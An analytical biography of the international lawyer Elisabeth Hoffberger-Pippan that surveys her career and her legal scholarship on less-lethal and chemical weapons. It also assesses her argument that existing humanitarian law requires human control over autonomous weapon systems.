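# Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan: career and work on weapons law

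## Education, research posts and present role

Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan is an Austrian international lawyer. She earned her doctorate at Johannes Kepler University Linz and has since held research posts at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP) in Berlin and the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF). She works on how international law applies to weapons, mainly autonomous, chemical and less-lethal ones. Less-lethal weapons, such as tear gas, Tasers and batons, are meant to incapacitate or deter without killing, although they can still kill.

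From October 2021 she headed the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), a research project that prepared recommendations for UN talks on these weapons. That year she also published an article on whether human control over autonomous weapons is already a legal requirement or only politically desirable. The question has become more pressing because states have not produced a treaty that would settle it. In November 2026 a five-day conference in Geneva failed to open treaty negotiations after Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is unsettled. The 128 countries involved will continue talks until 2028, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

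Until then, governments that want to know how much control their soldiers must keep over an autonomous weapon have to look to existing law. They include Germany, whose armed forces plan to use weapons with autonomous capabilities. In *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*, the lawyer Christian Marxsen (2026) observed that the international debate centres on a concept of human control that still needs defining.

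### The terms of the debate

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. States have not agreed on a binding definition. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a briefing on human control by the German parliament's research service, surveys the working definitions. Most of them describe a machine that, after activation, searches for, detects, selects, tracks and engages targets by itself, without a person directly steering or confirming each attack. Titles and documents from the UN talks often call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS.

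International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, does not forbid autonomous weapons systems as such. A party that uses one has the same duties as with any other weapon. It must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian from military targets, keep the use of force proportionate, and take precautions beforehand. Much of the difficulty is in the timing, because commanders can do some of the weighing before they launch the weapon, but other decisions depend on the situation at the moment of attack. The Bundestag researchers think autonomous systems reach their limits where the legal balancing is complex. Supporters of the weapons point to precision, speed and fewer human errors.

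Human control is the requirement that people keep a deciding role in the use of force by a weapon with autonomous functions. iPRAW argued to the government experts in Geneva in 2019, before Hoffberger-Pippan joined the panel, that focusing on this requirement offers a way to avoid the dispute over definitions. Its speaker asked the delegates to imagine two weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, one that only intercepts incoming munitions and one that also has other uses. A definition of autonomy puts both in the same class, but the control people need to keep over each may differ, which is presumably why the panel preferred to start with human control.

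The talks take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its member states gave the work to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which decides by consensus, so one state can block a result. The group's most recent mandate ran from 2024 to 2026 and called for elements of a "normative and operational framework". In September 2026 the group agreed on the report that went to the November conference.

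The Bundestag briefing describes the approach in these talks as having two tiers. The first would prohibit AWS that carry an unacceptable risk of breaking humanitarian law, including unpredictable systems and systems that target people directly. The second would limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use for all other AWS. The passage cites papers by the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, which both advocate new rules, so the two tiers are more safely read as a leading proposal than as something the states have accepted.

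### Linz, 2015 to 2020

The CV on Hoffberger-Pippan's PRIF staff page, *Dr Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan*, begins in 2015 at the Linz university's institute for international law, which also covers air law and international relations. She was a researcher and lecturer there, at predoctoral level until 2019 and then as a postdoc until 2020.

Hoffberger-Pippan submitted her doctoral thesis on less-lethal weapons in international law in Linz in 2019. Cambridge University Press published it as a book, *Less-Lethal Weapons under International Law*, in 2021. In the acknowledgements, she thanks her supervisor, Sigmar Stadlmeier, and her co-supervisor, Birgit Haslinger. She also thanks the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de Nicaragua in León, which hosted her as a visiting researcher and where Orlando José Mejía Herrera gave her academic support. She does not say when she was there.

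Hoffberger-Pippan later worked again with two people from her thesis years. Haslinger wrote a series of reports on Austrian subsidy law with her. Stuart Casey-Maslen, an honorary professor at the University of Pretoria's Centre for Human Rights, commented on the thesis while she was finishing it, wrote the book's foreword, and in 2023 published a chapter with her on human rights violations in Hong Kong. In the foreword he credits her with "mastery of the material". The praise is informed, but it should not count as an independent review because he had advised on the text.

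### SWP, iPRAW and the Austrian foreign ministry, 2020 to 2022

In 2020 she moved from teaching law to advising on policy, as an associate in SWP's International Security division. SWP is a research institute that advises the German parliament and federal government on foreign and security policy, and its core funding comes from the Federal Chancellery's budget. She also worked for iPRAW, a panel that SWP co-organised, and became head of the iPRAW project in October 2021.

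iPRAW was older than her part in it. Its first report, Dahlmann and Dickow (2017), *Focus on Technology and Application of Autonomous Weapons*, came out in August 2017. The panel set out its own constitution in iPRAW's *Focus on Computational Methods* (2017): the German Federal Foreign Office paid, SWP and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory in the United States jointly organised the work, and the organisers chose members for their expertise and for the range of professions and regions they came from. Robotics engineers, lawyers, political scientists and former military personnel sat on it, as Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* (2018) noted when the panel presented its third report during a GGE meeting in April 2018.

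The panel addressed its advice to the states in the GGE but had no official role there. It stressed that its findings did not represent the position of any government, including Germany's. But Germany takes part in the talks, and readers of iPRAW's recommendations should know that a German ministry financed them. Nothing in the arrangement shows that the ministry steered the results.

It is hard to tell how much of iPRAW's output is Hoffberger-Pippan's. PRIF lists two of the panel's 2021 reports among her publications. One gives updated recommendations to the GGE on regulation and human control, and the other examines national rules on AWS and military AI. The panel is the named author of both. She headed it for only the last three months of that year, so the reports' date does not establish that she directed them. An undated author note from her time in Berlin, on Völkerrechtsblog's page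 *Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan*, confirms both posts but does not describe her tasks.

Hoffberger-Pippan wrote one SWP paper in 2021 with Anja Dahlmann and Lydia Wachs, and two in 2022 with Vanessa Vohs and Paula Köhler. The English text from SWP (2022) is an example of her work there. It reviews the positions of China, the United States and Russia, then suggests that the German defence ministry prepare a national position on AWS together with the Foreign Office. This advice to specific ministries differs from the treaty analysis in her thesis.

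In 2022 she was also an attachée in the Department of Human Rights and Minority Issues of the Austrian Ministry for European and International Affairs. Her TU Wien profile, *Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan*, and several others go straight from iPRAW to PRIF, and only the CV on PRIF's page includes the ministry post. It gives the year and department but doesn't describe her duties.

### PRIF and CBWNet, since 2023

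PRIF, which she joined in 2023, studies the causes of violent conflict and the conditions for peace. It is a non-university institute of the Leibniz Association, a group of German research institutes that the federal and state governments fund jointly. PRIF also advises policymakers. In its review of 2025, it described a project with the Technical University of Darmstadt to develop AI-based methods of crisis prevention and foresight for future use in this advisory work.

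Her staff page lists her in the research group on biological and chemical weapons control, within the International Security department. The move to Frankfurt took her back towards a subject of her thesis, which had covered the treaties on chemical and biological weapons as well as the law on tear gas and similar agents. According to PRIF's *Research Group Biological and Chemical Weapons Control*, the group studies how the norms against these weapons are affected by violations, disputes by states over the norms, unproven allegations and disinformation campaigns. It also studies how political, legal and technical means could improve compliance. An undated profile by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, *Dr Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan*, lists her topics at PRIF as verification, compliance and the role of artificial intelligence in the military.

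Much of the group's work on compliance is part of CBWNet, a joint project on norms against chemical and biological weapons. PRIF runs it with a centre for science and peace research at the University of Hamburg, the chair for public and international law at the University of Giessen, and the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg (IFSH). IFSH's *The CBW network for a comprehensive reinforcement of norms* cites the repeated use of chemical weapons in Syria as one reason for the project. The partners examine how states and others challenge the prohibitions, and how new technology, international tensions or terrorism might affect them. Where they find a norm weakening, they are to propose ways to strengthen it.

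The federal research ministry funded CBWNet from April 2022 to March 2026 and has approved further funding until 2028. Hoffberger-Pippan therefore joined after the project had started. Her author note in the April 2023 blog post *Taming the Lions* lists her as part of CBWNet and gives AI-enabled military technology as her other focus. The University of Giessen's undated profile, *Dr. Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan*, also lists her as part of the project. Neither profile establishes that she belongs to the team in the second funding period.

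The latest dated evidence of her post is *Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan*, a page in the 2025 schedule of European Forum Alpbach, an annual conference in the Austrian Alps. It lists her as a Senior Researcher at PRIF. Her PRIF staff page gives the same title, but the CV there calls the position "Postdoctoral Researcher" and the publications stop in March 2024.

### The range of her publications

That list has 38 works, counting a duplicated blog post once. Many of them have nothing to do with weapons. Seven concern state aid, the public subsidies that EU law restricts. She wrote four of these with Haslinger for the *European State Aid Law Quarterly*, on Austrian court cases and on subsidies during the Covid-19 pandemic. The other three, which she wrote alone, are yearly surveys of Austrian and German judgments.

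She has also written about companies and human rights. This work includes a 2017 article on the French law that requires parent companies to watch for human rights abuses, a 2020 article on plans for a German supply chain act, and two book reviews. She has also written on the European Union's values clause, the linking of EU databases and fundamental rights, and claims for the return of cultural property. *Taming the Lions*, on the role of industry in the AWS debate, combines her interests in companies and weapons.

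Her first listed publications on weapons date from 2017 and are an article on non-lethal weapons and a blog post on the US military's use of depleted uranium munitions in Syria. She has often blogged about wars as they happened. In 2022 she and Sebastian Wuschka discussed the International Court of Justice's order in Ukraine's case against Russia. In October 2023 she wrote alone about mass evacuations in Gaza, and in March 2024 she and Frank Kuhn covered a Dutch court's ban on exporting F-35 parts to Israel. Such posts appear within days or weeks of the event and give a specialist's reading of a new order or military practice, but they have less room than a journal article for case law and state practice.

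She has also edited two yearbooks on digitalisation and law with Ruth Ladeck and Peter Ivankovics. One of them contains Steiger's *Der Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI) bei der Anwendung militärischer Gewalt im Völkerrecht* (2023), a chapter on artificial intelligence and the use of military force. The Bundestag researchers cited Steiger's chapter in 2026 for their working definition of AWS.

Eight works on the list have autonomous weapons in their titles. Seven are from 2021 and 2022, a period she spent mostly at SWP and iPRAW, and one is later. Five are the SWP papers she wrote with colleagues and the two panel reports. She wrote two alone: the article on whether the law requires human control and a review of Daniele Amoroso's book on AWS and international law. The eighth is *Taming the Lions*, which PRIF lists twice, once under her name alone and once as a joint work with Vanessa Vohs.

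## Research on less-lethal and chemical weapons

Hoffberger-Pippan's longest work on weapons is about those that police officers carry. In her doctoral thesis, *Non-Lethal Weapons and Public International Law* (2019), she examined how far international law addresses batons, electroshock weapons, tear gas and similar devices. She then wrote guidelines for lawmakers, practitioners and lawyers. The 2021 book follows the same plan. In its introduction, she says that legal writing on these weapons almost stopped after 2009, until the police response to protests in Hong Kong, Paris and Venezuela revived the subject.

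Cambridge describes the book as the first monograph on all the bodies of international law that apply to such weapons. That may be true of books, but David Fidler had attempted a comprehensive legal analysis in a 1999 article, *The International Legal Implications of “Non-Lethal” Weapons*. Fidler thought the weapons might worsen international law's crisis in controlling war. Hoffberger-Pippan is more confident in the law, particularly human rights law. Casey-Maslen thinks her confidence is well supported, though he had advised her on the thesis.

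### Why she gave up the term "non-lethal"

The US Department of Defense and NATO both define non-lethal weapons as weapons designed to incapacitate people or disable equipment with few deaths or permanent injuries. NATO's definition specifies only a "low probability" of death. Rubber bullets killed or badly wounded many people in Northern Ireland in the 1970s, often by hitting the eye or the temple. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an incapacitating gas into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage siege, and more than a hundred hostages died. Hoffberger-Pippan returns to the siege several times in the book.

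*Non-Lethal Weapons* (Hoffberger, 2017), an article she published before her thesis, reported that many authors found the term misleading. She kept it because most states used it and she thought the choice of words had no practical importance. The thesis still has "non-lethal" in its title. In the book, she calls the term a misnomer and uses "less-lethal" instead, but warns that this name also draws attention away from the danger. Whether such a weapon kills can depend on the victim's age and health and on how it is used.

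The dispute over names reflects a legal dispute about what makes a weapon less-lethal. If the manufacturer's intention decides, a rubber bullet stays in the category however many people it kills. Hoffberger-Pippan argues that recent human rights judgments support a test based on the effects a weapon has actually had. This seems the better test, but it requires ballistic and medical evidence before lawyers can classify a weapon.

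### The three dimensions and the method

The "three-dimensional perspective" in the subtitle refers to humanitarian law, human rights law and disarmament treaties. The book also covers international criminal law, but in only about three pages, compared with about seventy on human rights.

Hoffberger-Pippan reads arms control, humanitarian and human rights law together because each has gaps. Arms control treaties cover only a few types of less-lethal weapon. Humanitarian law applies to all weapons in armed conflict, but many of its rules are vague. Human rights treaties protect life and physical integrity but don't mention these weapons.

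Hoffberger-Pippan first sorts less-lethal weapons into seven types: acoustic, biological, chemical, electrical, electromagnetic, kinetic and optical. She then starts her legal analysis from the freedom of states to arm themselves. *Less-Lethal Weapons and International Law* (Hoffberger-Pippan, 2021), the book's central chapter, cites the International Court of Justice's 1986 ruling in the Nicaragua case that only rules a state has accepted can limit its armaments. She looks for such rules first in arms control treaties and then in the other three bodies of law. Besides treaties and customary law, she uses court judgments, military manuals, state practice and non-binding UN documents.

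There are too many less-lethal weapons to examine one by one, so Hoffberger-Pippan studies examples of each type and generalises from them. However, a conclusion about one acoustic device may not apply to another with a different range or volume.

Hoffberger-Pippan's *Guidelines on Less-Lethal Weapons* (2021) is intended mainly for states, their legislatures and other public institutions, and covers policing, armed conflict and occupation. It lists thumbscrews, spiked weapons and electrified restraints under the heading "Unlawful weapons". Its advice on using tear gas and similar agents covers minimum distances and confined spaces. For rubber bullets and other impact weapons, the advice covers sensitive parts of the body and the risks to pregnant, elderly and disabled people.

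### Tear gas at a protest, in battle and under occupation

Hoffberger-Pippan's research needs more than one body of law because the rules for a weapon such as tear gas depend on whether it is used in warfare or law enforcement. The Chemical Weapons Convention classes tear gas as a riot control agent, a chemical that quickly irritates the senses or disables people and whose effects disappear soon after exposure ends. Member states may not use such agents "as a method of warfare", as *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities* explains, but they may use them for law enforcement.

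Humanitarian law does not apply to a protest in peacetime, and the Convention does not prohibit police from using the gas there, so the use must be judged under human rights law. The police need a legal basis for using the gas, and force must be necessary. They must also keep the harm proportionate and take precautions to limit it. A government that meets these conditions may still violate the freedom of assembly if it breaks up a peaceful demonstration without good reason.

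Even when the police may lawfully carry an agent, using it in a confined space can be unlawful. Hoffberger cites *Tali v. Estonia*, a 2014 case about pepper spray in custody, in which the European Court of Human Rights stressed the risk to health in confined spaces. The spray can cause vomiting and breathing problems.

The Convention forbids tear gas in battle, though police may use it. Lawyers widely accept that customary law also forbids its use in battle, in civil wars as well as wars between states. According to Leiden Law Blog's *Is there any limitation on the use of tear gas*, the battlefield ban arose from fear that an army attacked with tear gas might reply with a deadlier chemical. The Trench's *From irritant to tear-gas* (2020) reported that the United States still saw battlefield roles for irritants, in breach of the Convention.

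In 2017 she proposed a second ground for the battlefield ban. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. Hoffberger feared that armies could nearly always get around this rule with less-lethal weapons by claiming that the military advantage outweighed the suffering. She wanted a limit beyond which suffering could not be weighed against military advantage.

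Hoffberger-Pippan based her argument on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires an interpreter to take account of other relevant rules that bind the parties. In her view, arms control treaties are relevant because, like the rule against unnecessary suffering, they aim to reduce the suffering weapons cause. These treaties contain no exception for proportionate use. She concluded that the less-lethal weapons they cover, including riot control agents, cause unnecessary suffering and that no military advantage can justify them.

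The weapons lawyer Hays Parks had rejected this use of arms control treaties because their purpose differs from the Protocol's. Hoffberger replied that the interpretive rule requires only that the other treaty can help with interpretation, not that the two have identical purposes. This answers Parks's general objection, but tear gas remains a difficult case. If states banned the gas in war because they feared escalation, the ban is weak evidence that the gas itself causes unnecessary suffering. Hoffberger also conceded that state practice was too inconsistent to show which weapons break the rule against unnecessary suffering. Whichever view is right, the Chemical Weapons Convention already forbids its parties to use tear gas in battle.

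Occupied territory falls between these cases because an occupying army may still be fighting but also has to keep public order. Hoffberger-Pippan describes this duty as bringing military operations closer to law enforcement. The Convention's exception can cover soldiers who use tear gas to disperse a riot, since they are doing police work. Human rights law, read together with the law of occupation, then limits how they use it. If they fire the gas at fighters to drive them out of a building, they are using it as a method of warfare.

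The legal answer therefore depends on what the soldiers are doing, which is hard to classify in mixed cases, such as a crowd that includes armed fighters. A careful reading of the treaties can identify the two sets of rules and where they meet, but applying them also requires establishing who was in the crowd and why the soldiers fired.

### Whether soldiers must use the least harmful means

On the traditional view of humanitarian law, soldiers may attack enemy combatants with lethal force until the combatants surrender or are otherwise out of action, and need not try to capture them first. However, a soldier who could disable an enemy with a less-lethal weapon might have no right to kill him.

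The opposing position has a long history. Jean Pictet, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, argued that soldiers should not kill an enemy they could just as well capture or wound. Israel's Supreme Court held in 2006 that the army may not kill a civilian who takes part in hostilities if a less harmful means is available. That judgment concerned civilians and rested partly on Israeli domestic law, so it does not establish a general duty towards enemy soldiers. In the book, Hoffberger-Pippan discusses Pictet's argument, the judgment, and later work by Nils Melzer and Ryan Goodman.

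Her 2017 article supports a narrower duty, under which soldiers who incapacitate an enemy with a weapon must then spare him and look after him. Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on people who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight). Hoffberger gives the example of a grenade that temporarily blinds enemy soldiers so that the attackers can shoot them at less risk to themselves. She says armies have often done this and that it is clearly illegal. The duty begins only after the weapon has worked, so it does not require anyone to choose the grenade over a rifle.

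She concluded from this that less-lethal weapons have limited value against enemy combatants, because the army must then protect and guard each person it incapacitates. She saw more use for them in securing checkpoints, closing off sensitive sites and dispersing crowds during a conflict.

In the book's introduction, Hoffberger-Pippan assumes that human rights law continues to apply in armed conflict and complements humanitarian law. She does not commit herself to a wider duty there, but her assumption supports those who want soldiers to use lethal force less often, because human rights law treats it as a last resort. She adds that in wartime human rights often have to be interpreted in the light of humanitarian law, so her assumption does not displace the traditional view in open combat. The argument for restraint is much stronger in a prisoner-of-war camp, where the captor already has control.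 The Third Geneva Convention treats the use of weapons against prisoners as an extreme measure that guards may take only after warnings.

### Customary law and chemical attacks

The disagreement over tear gas in war also shows why the method of identifying customary law matters. A customary rule binds states that have not signed the relevant treaty. To prove one, a lawyer has to show that states generally follow the rule and do so because they regard it as law. Neither is easy to show when the evidence consists of military manuals, diplomatic statements, and conduct that may contradict them.

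In 2021, Hoffberger-Pippan published a German-language chapter whose title, as listed by PRIF, translates as "Methodology for establishing the existence of customary humanitarian law: the course of an inquiry using the example of chemical weapons". It appeared among the papers of the 2019 Austrian conference on international law. Chemical weapons are a useful test case because their prohibition is widely accepted, yet some states have used them. A violation does not by itself end a customary rule. If the state responsible denies the attack or claims an exception, its response can even count as evidence that it recognises the rule.

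Investigators have to establish whether a chemical attack took place, because studying the wording of a rule cannot show whether a government obeyed it. Syria had accepted a clear rule, but a team at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) found reasonable grounds to believe that government forces had carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017. According to The Trench's *Chloropicrin and its alleged use in the Ukrainian war (part 3)*, this was the first time the organisation's secretariat had formally accused a member state of using such weapons.

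Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, disputes can go to the International Court of Justice only if both states agree. In June 2023 Canada and the Netherlands sued Syria there under the Convention against Torture instead, claiming that Syria's violations included using chemical weapons to intimidate and punish civilians. Two months later Hoffberger-Pippan and Barry de Vries discussed this legal route in a PRIF blog post, *Chemical Attacks under the Convention against Torture: A New Possible Avenue?*

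Lawyers do not usually treat chemical weapons as instruments of torture. The OWP's *Syria brought to international court on torture charges* explains the two governments' argument that the attacks met the definition in the Convention against Torture because they caused severe pain and had a purpose such as punishment, intimidation or coercion. The pain is probably easier to prove than the purpose, because a government could say that it used the gas to take ground from enemy fighters. That use would still violate the Chemical Weapons Convention.

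Hoffberger-Pippan had already connected weapons with torture in 2017, when she considered a long-range acoustic device, which emits a piercing noise that affects civilians and combatants alike within its range. She argued that military necessity could never justify an indiscriminate weapon if its effects amounted to torture, because the ban on torture allows no exceptions. She wanted courts to judge each case separately, since the length and intensity of exposure would matter. Applying that approach to chemical attacks would require medical evidence about the victims as well as proof of what the attackers intended.

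## The argument that the law requires human control

In her 2021 article "Autonomous Weapon Systems and Human Control: Politically Desired or also Legally Required?", published in the *Max Planck Yearbook of United Nations Law, Volume 24 (2020)*, Hoffberger-Pippan argues that existing humanitarian law requires human control over autonomous weapons. Her book on less-lethal weapons starts from the principle that states are free to arm themselves, limited only by rules they have accepted. That principle makes her argument about autonomous weapons harder to make, because no treaty mentions human control.

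*Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle* (Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs, 2021) reported wide political agreement that people must keep a decisive role when armed forces kill. But a diplomat who calls human control essential may only be describing a policy, which does not help prove a customary rule. It is safer to derive the requirement from rules that states have already accepted. Those rules and Hoffberger-Pippan's 2021 review of Daniele Amoroso's book *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Law* are enough to reconstruct the argument her thesis needs, though not her own wording of it.

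### Whether there must be control, and how much

The article separates the question of whether the law requires any human control at all (human control *in abstracto*) from the question of how much control a particular use requires and what form it should take (human control *in concreto*). For example, a person might approve each target, watch the attack with the power to stop it, or set limits before launch.

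A ship's defence system that shoots down incoming missiles has only seconds to react, so it would be useless if an officer had to approve every shot. The officer can still decide when to switch it on, which part of the sky it covers and when to shut it down because an airliner is approaching. A weapon that searches a town for military vehicles over several hours poses a different problem, because civilians will move in and out of the area during that time. People may need to control both weapons, but in very different ways.

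Her review gives a good reason to separate the question of whether the law requires human control from the question of how much it requires. Amoroso concludes that human control is legally and morally required, but that its type and degree depend on the weapon, the target and the surroundings. Hoffberger-Pippan takes the book's central message to be that no single solution will fit all autonomous weapons. If lawyers treated the two questions as one, their failure to name a fixed amount of control would look like proof that the law requires none. Other duties in humanitarian law also depend on circumstances. For example, commanders must take all feasible precautions before an attack, even though the treaty cannot list what is feasible in every battle.

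The separation also has a drawback, because a requirement that applies to every weapon has to be weak enough for the ship's defence system to meet. Hoffberger-Pippan notes in the review that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines AWS broadly enough to include air defence systems and sentry weapons that armed forces already use. Unless all of these are illegal, human control in abstracto cannot require a person to approve each attack.

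### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The argument begins with the premise, which hardly anyone disputes, that a party using an AWS has the same duties as with any other weapon. The next step is to ask what it takes to fulfil them.

Distinction is easiest with equipment, since a sensor may recognise a tank quite reliably. It is harder with people, because a civilian can lose protection by taking part in the fighting, and a soldier can gain it by surrendering or being badly wounded. Both changes can happen within seconds and may depend on what the person intends.

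Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Software can estimate how many people are likely to be inside a blast radius. The military advantage is harder to estimate because it depends on circumstances that can change within hours. Destroying a bridge, for example, may no longer be useful once the enemy has crossed it. In her review, Hoffberger-Pippan stresses Amoroso's finding that proportionality causes particular trouble in dynamic targeting, where unforeseen circumstances arise during the operation. She also reports his view that this does not make AWS unlawful as such, and that lawyers must assess each military scenario individually.

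The argument rests mainly on the rules on precautions. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify the target, choose means that reduce civilian harm and refrain from attacks likely to be disproportionate. An attack must also stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The people who plan or decide can do none of this unless they understand what the weapon will do and where. They therefore need some control over it (the requirement in abstracto), and how much they need depends on the weapon and the place (the requirement in concreto).

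The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) supports this step, since it treats "context-specific human assessments" as something humanitarian law already requires. A sceptic could answer that the wording of Article 57 proves little, because its drafters wrote in the 1970s, when only people could plan or decide on an attack, and may have mentioned people without meaning to exclude machines. But a machine cannot bear a legal duty, so someone has to answer for the verification even if software carries it out.

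Criminal liability provides a further, though weaker, reason for human control. Hoffberger-Pippan explains in her review that the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, which prosecutors would struggle to prove against a software developer whose weapon killed civilians. Amoroso agrees with the court that foreseeing and accepting the risk is not enough. Hoffberger-Pippan found his arguments convincing but wanted more on the opposing view. GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, likewise describes a gap in accountability that grows when nobody has meaningful control over targeting in real time. This is a good argument for creating a new rule, but it does not show that one already exists, because the law contains no general principle that someone must be convictable for every wrongful death in war.

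### What the Martens Clause can add

If a machine could one day apply the rules on attacks without help, those rules would leave a gap that the Martens Clause might fill. Under the version in Additional Protocol I, civilians and combatants in cases no treaty covers remain protected by principles of international law derived from established custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. The clause first appeared in the preamble to a Hague convention of 1899. Versions of it followed in the Hague convention of 1907, the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and both Additional Protocols of 1977 (ICRC 2017). The preamble to the CCW also contains it.

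Lawyers disagree about what the clause does. On the narrowest reading, it is a reminder that customary law still applies to matters that treaties don't cover, so a state cannot treat a weapon as lawful merely because no treaty bans it. This reading offers very little support for Hoffberger-Pippan's thesis, since she would still have to prove that there is a customary rule on human control.

On a middle reading, the clause is a guide to interpretation. If a rule has two possible meanings, lawyers should choose the one that better fits humanity and public conscience. The clause creates no new duty on this view, but it could settle the dispute over Article 57 in favour of human judgement.

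The strongest reading of the clause treats humanity and public conscience as independent sources of law. The Arms Control Association, a US research and advocacy group, says the clause obliges states to consider the moral implications of new technology and requires the technology to comply with both standards. Human Rights Watch argued in 2018 that weapons without meaningful human control would violate both, and that states should therefore ban them before anyone builds them. This reading is difficult to apply because someone has to establish what the public conscience dictates. Opinion polls, UN votes and scientists' statements all point to public unease, but states have never agreed that such evidence can outlaw a weapon.

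The International Court of Justice has not settled the question. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which Hoffberger-Pippan cites in her review, the court called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology. But it used the clause mainly to confirm that humanitarian law applies to nuclear weapons, and it found no comprehensive ban on them. This suggests that the clause alone is unlikely to outlaw a drone.

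Her thesis about present law needs only the middle reading of the clause, not the strongest, because the rules on attacks already supply most of the argument and the clause just has to tip their interpretation towards human control. The clause is written for cases that existing agreements do not cover, so it is hard to argue both that the rules already require human control and that the clause applies because they do not. The middle reading avoids this problem because it treats the clause as a guide to interpreting the rules, which does not presuppose a gap in them.

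Hoffberger-Pippan leans in this direction in the review, where she calls human dignity "an arguably legal norm" that shapes how lawyers interpret other norms. Following Amoroso, she also presents the clause as more than an expression of ethics. But she mistakenly says that it refers to "the principles of human dignity". The treaties refer to principles of humanity, and the difference matters because those principles may require only that armies spare people needless suffering, which a precise machine might do better than a frightened soldier.

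### If a machine followed every rule

Suppose an army has thoroughly tested a weapon that distinguishes civilians from fighters more reliably than an infantry platoon does and never fires when the expected harm is excessive. The weapon meets every requirement in the treaties, none of which mentions human control. A state could reasonably say that it has met its legal obligations and that a further demand for human control is political.

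One answer is that no such weapon exists for the harder decisions. That may well be true, but then the law requires human control only until one is built. Rosert and Sauer's *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* points out that campaigners take a risk when they call AWS unlawful because they are indiscriminate, since the weapons become acceptable once people consider them able to distinguish civilians from combatants. Any argument that rests only on the machine's poor performance has the same weakness.

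A better answer is that the duties bind people. However good the weapon is, a commander has to judge whether a particular attack in a particular place will be lawful, and that judgement requires some control. But she can make it before launch. If she knows how the weapon behaves, has confined it to a small area for twenty minutes and has good reason to expect no civilians there, she has arguably met her duties under Article 57. On this argument, she need not watch the screen afterwards unless circumstances might change in a way the weapon could not handle.

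*Autonomous control is human control*, an essay on the ICRC's blog, would reduce the requirement further. It argues that because people write a weapon's software, the machine carries out decision processes that people have defined. If that were enough, every AWS would be under human control and the requirement in abstracto would exclude nothing. The essay is right that programming is a form of influence, but a programmer who finished work two years before an attack cannot have assessed the market street where the weapon is firing. Machine learning further weakens the link between the programmer and the weapon's decisions, because developers may be unable to explain how the system gets from input to output, a problem Hoffberger-Pippan raises in her review.

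A modest version of the legal argument therefore withstands the reply. Existing law plausibly requires that a person can assess each attack in its context and limit the weapon accordingly. It is much harder to show that the same rules require a person to stay involved until impact, or that they would require human involvement however well machines performed.

Shany and Shereshevsky accept this difficulty in *Programmed to Obey* (2025). They make what they call a normative argument against AWS, which holds even if the weapons follow the rules on the conduct of hostilities better than people do. In the terms of Hoffberger-Pippan's title, their argument gives a reason to desire human control where those rules may not require it.

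### Dignity and Kant

One argument for requiring human control is based on human dignity. It holds that people must never be treated merely as objects, an idea that goes back to Immanuel Kant, and that a machine treats a person this way when it selects them for death. Koch explains in *Human Dignity and “Autonomous” Robotics* that the argument is attractive because a prohibition based on dignity does not lapse when the technology improves, which could make the requirement permanent. One difficulty he points to is that Kant saw dignity as belonging to people as beings that the senses cannot grasp, so no measurement of what a weapon does to its victims can show whether it violates their dignity.

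In her review, Hoffberger-Pippan endorses Amoroso's view that respect for dignity requires human agency over targeting decisions. She refers to a 2006 judgment in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court relied on the same Kantian idea. The court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down hijacked airliners, because the state would have treated the passengers as mere objects. The case is a limited precedent for war because it concerned innocent passengers in peacetime, whereas humanitarian law lets soldiers kill enemy combatants, often from a great distance and without knowing who they are. Someone who relies on dignity has to explain why killing a combatant with a missile violates it if software launches the missile but not if a person does.

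She returned to the subject in Hoffberger-Pippan (2022), *Rethinking Norms in Times of Algorithmic Decision Making*. She observes that various states and researchers justify human control with deontological ethics, which judges an act by duties, rather than utilitarian ethics, which judges it by its consequences. She traces this reasoning largely to Kant and sees his influence extending beyond the Geneva talks to a wider "digital constitutionalization" of the rules for AI-enabled systems.

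The article on Kant adds a possible reason why the law should still require human control even if machines improve, which the rules on attacks cannot provide. It also offers evidence of how governments think. But a state that appeals to dignity in Geneva has not necessarily accepted a legal duty, so it is still hard to separate policy from law. Hoffberger-Pippan concludes confidently that AI-enabled weapons cannot shatter the core of international law and that people will stay in control. That is partly a prediction, and it looks less secure four years later. ICRC (2026) warns that looser limits on where and against what armed forces use these weapons, along with swarms and AI in targeting, risk eroding existing restrictions in humanitarian law.

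### German legal opinion in November 2026

The Bundestag briefing of 6 November 2026 comes close to the view that only the result counts. Bundestag researchers wrote it for a single member, and it does not represent the parliament's position. Wiegold (2026), in *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen*, quotes its conclusion that compliance with humanitarian law must be assured in the result, whether a person or a machine decides on an attack. The amount of human intervention needed depends mainly on the state of the technology and the performance of the weapon. The law does not prescribe which decisions a person must take part in, or to what extent.

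The researchers and Hoffberger-Pippan hold similar views on control in concreto, since both make the amount of control depend on circumstances. They disagree about whether there is a minimum. If technology determines how much human intervention is necessary, a good enough weapon might need none.

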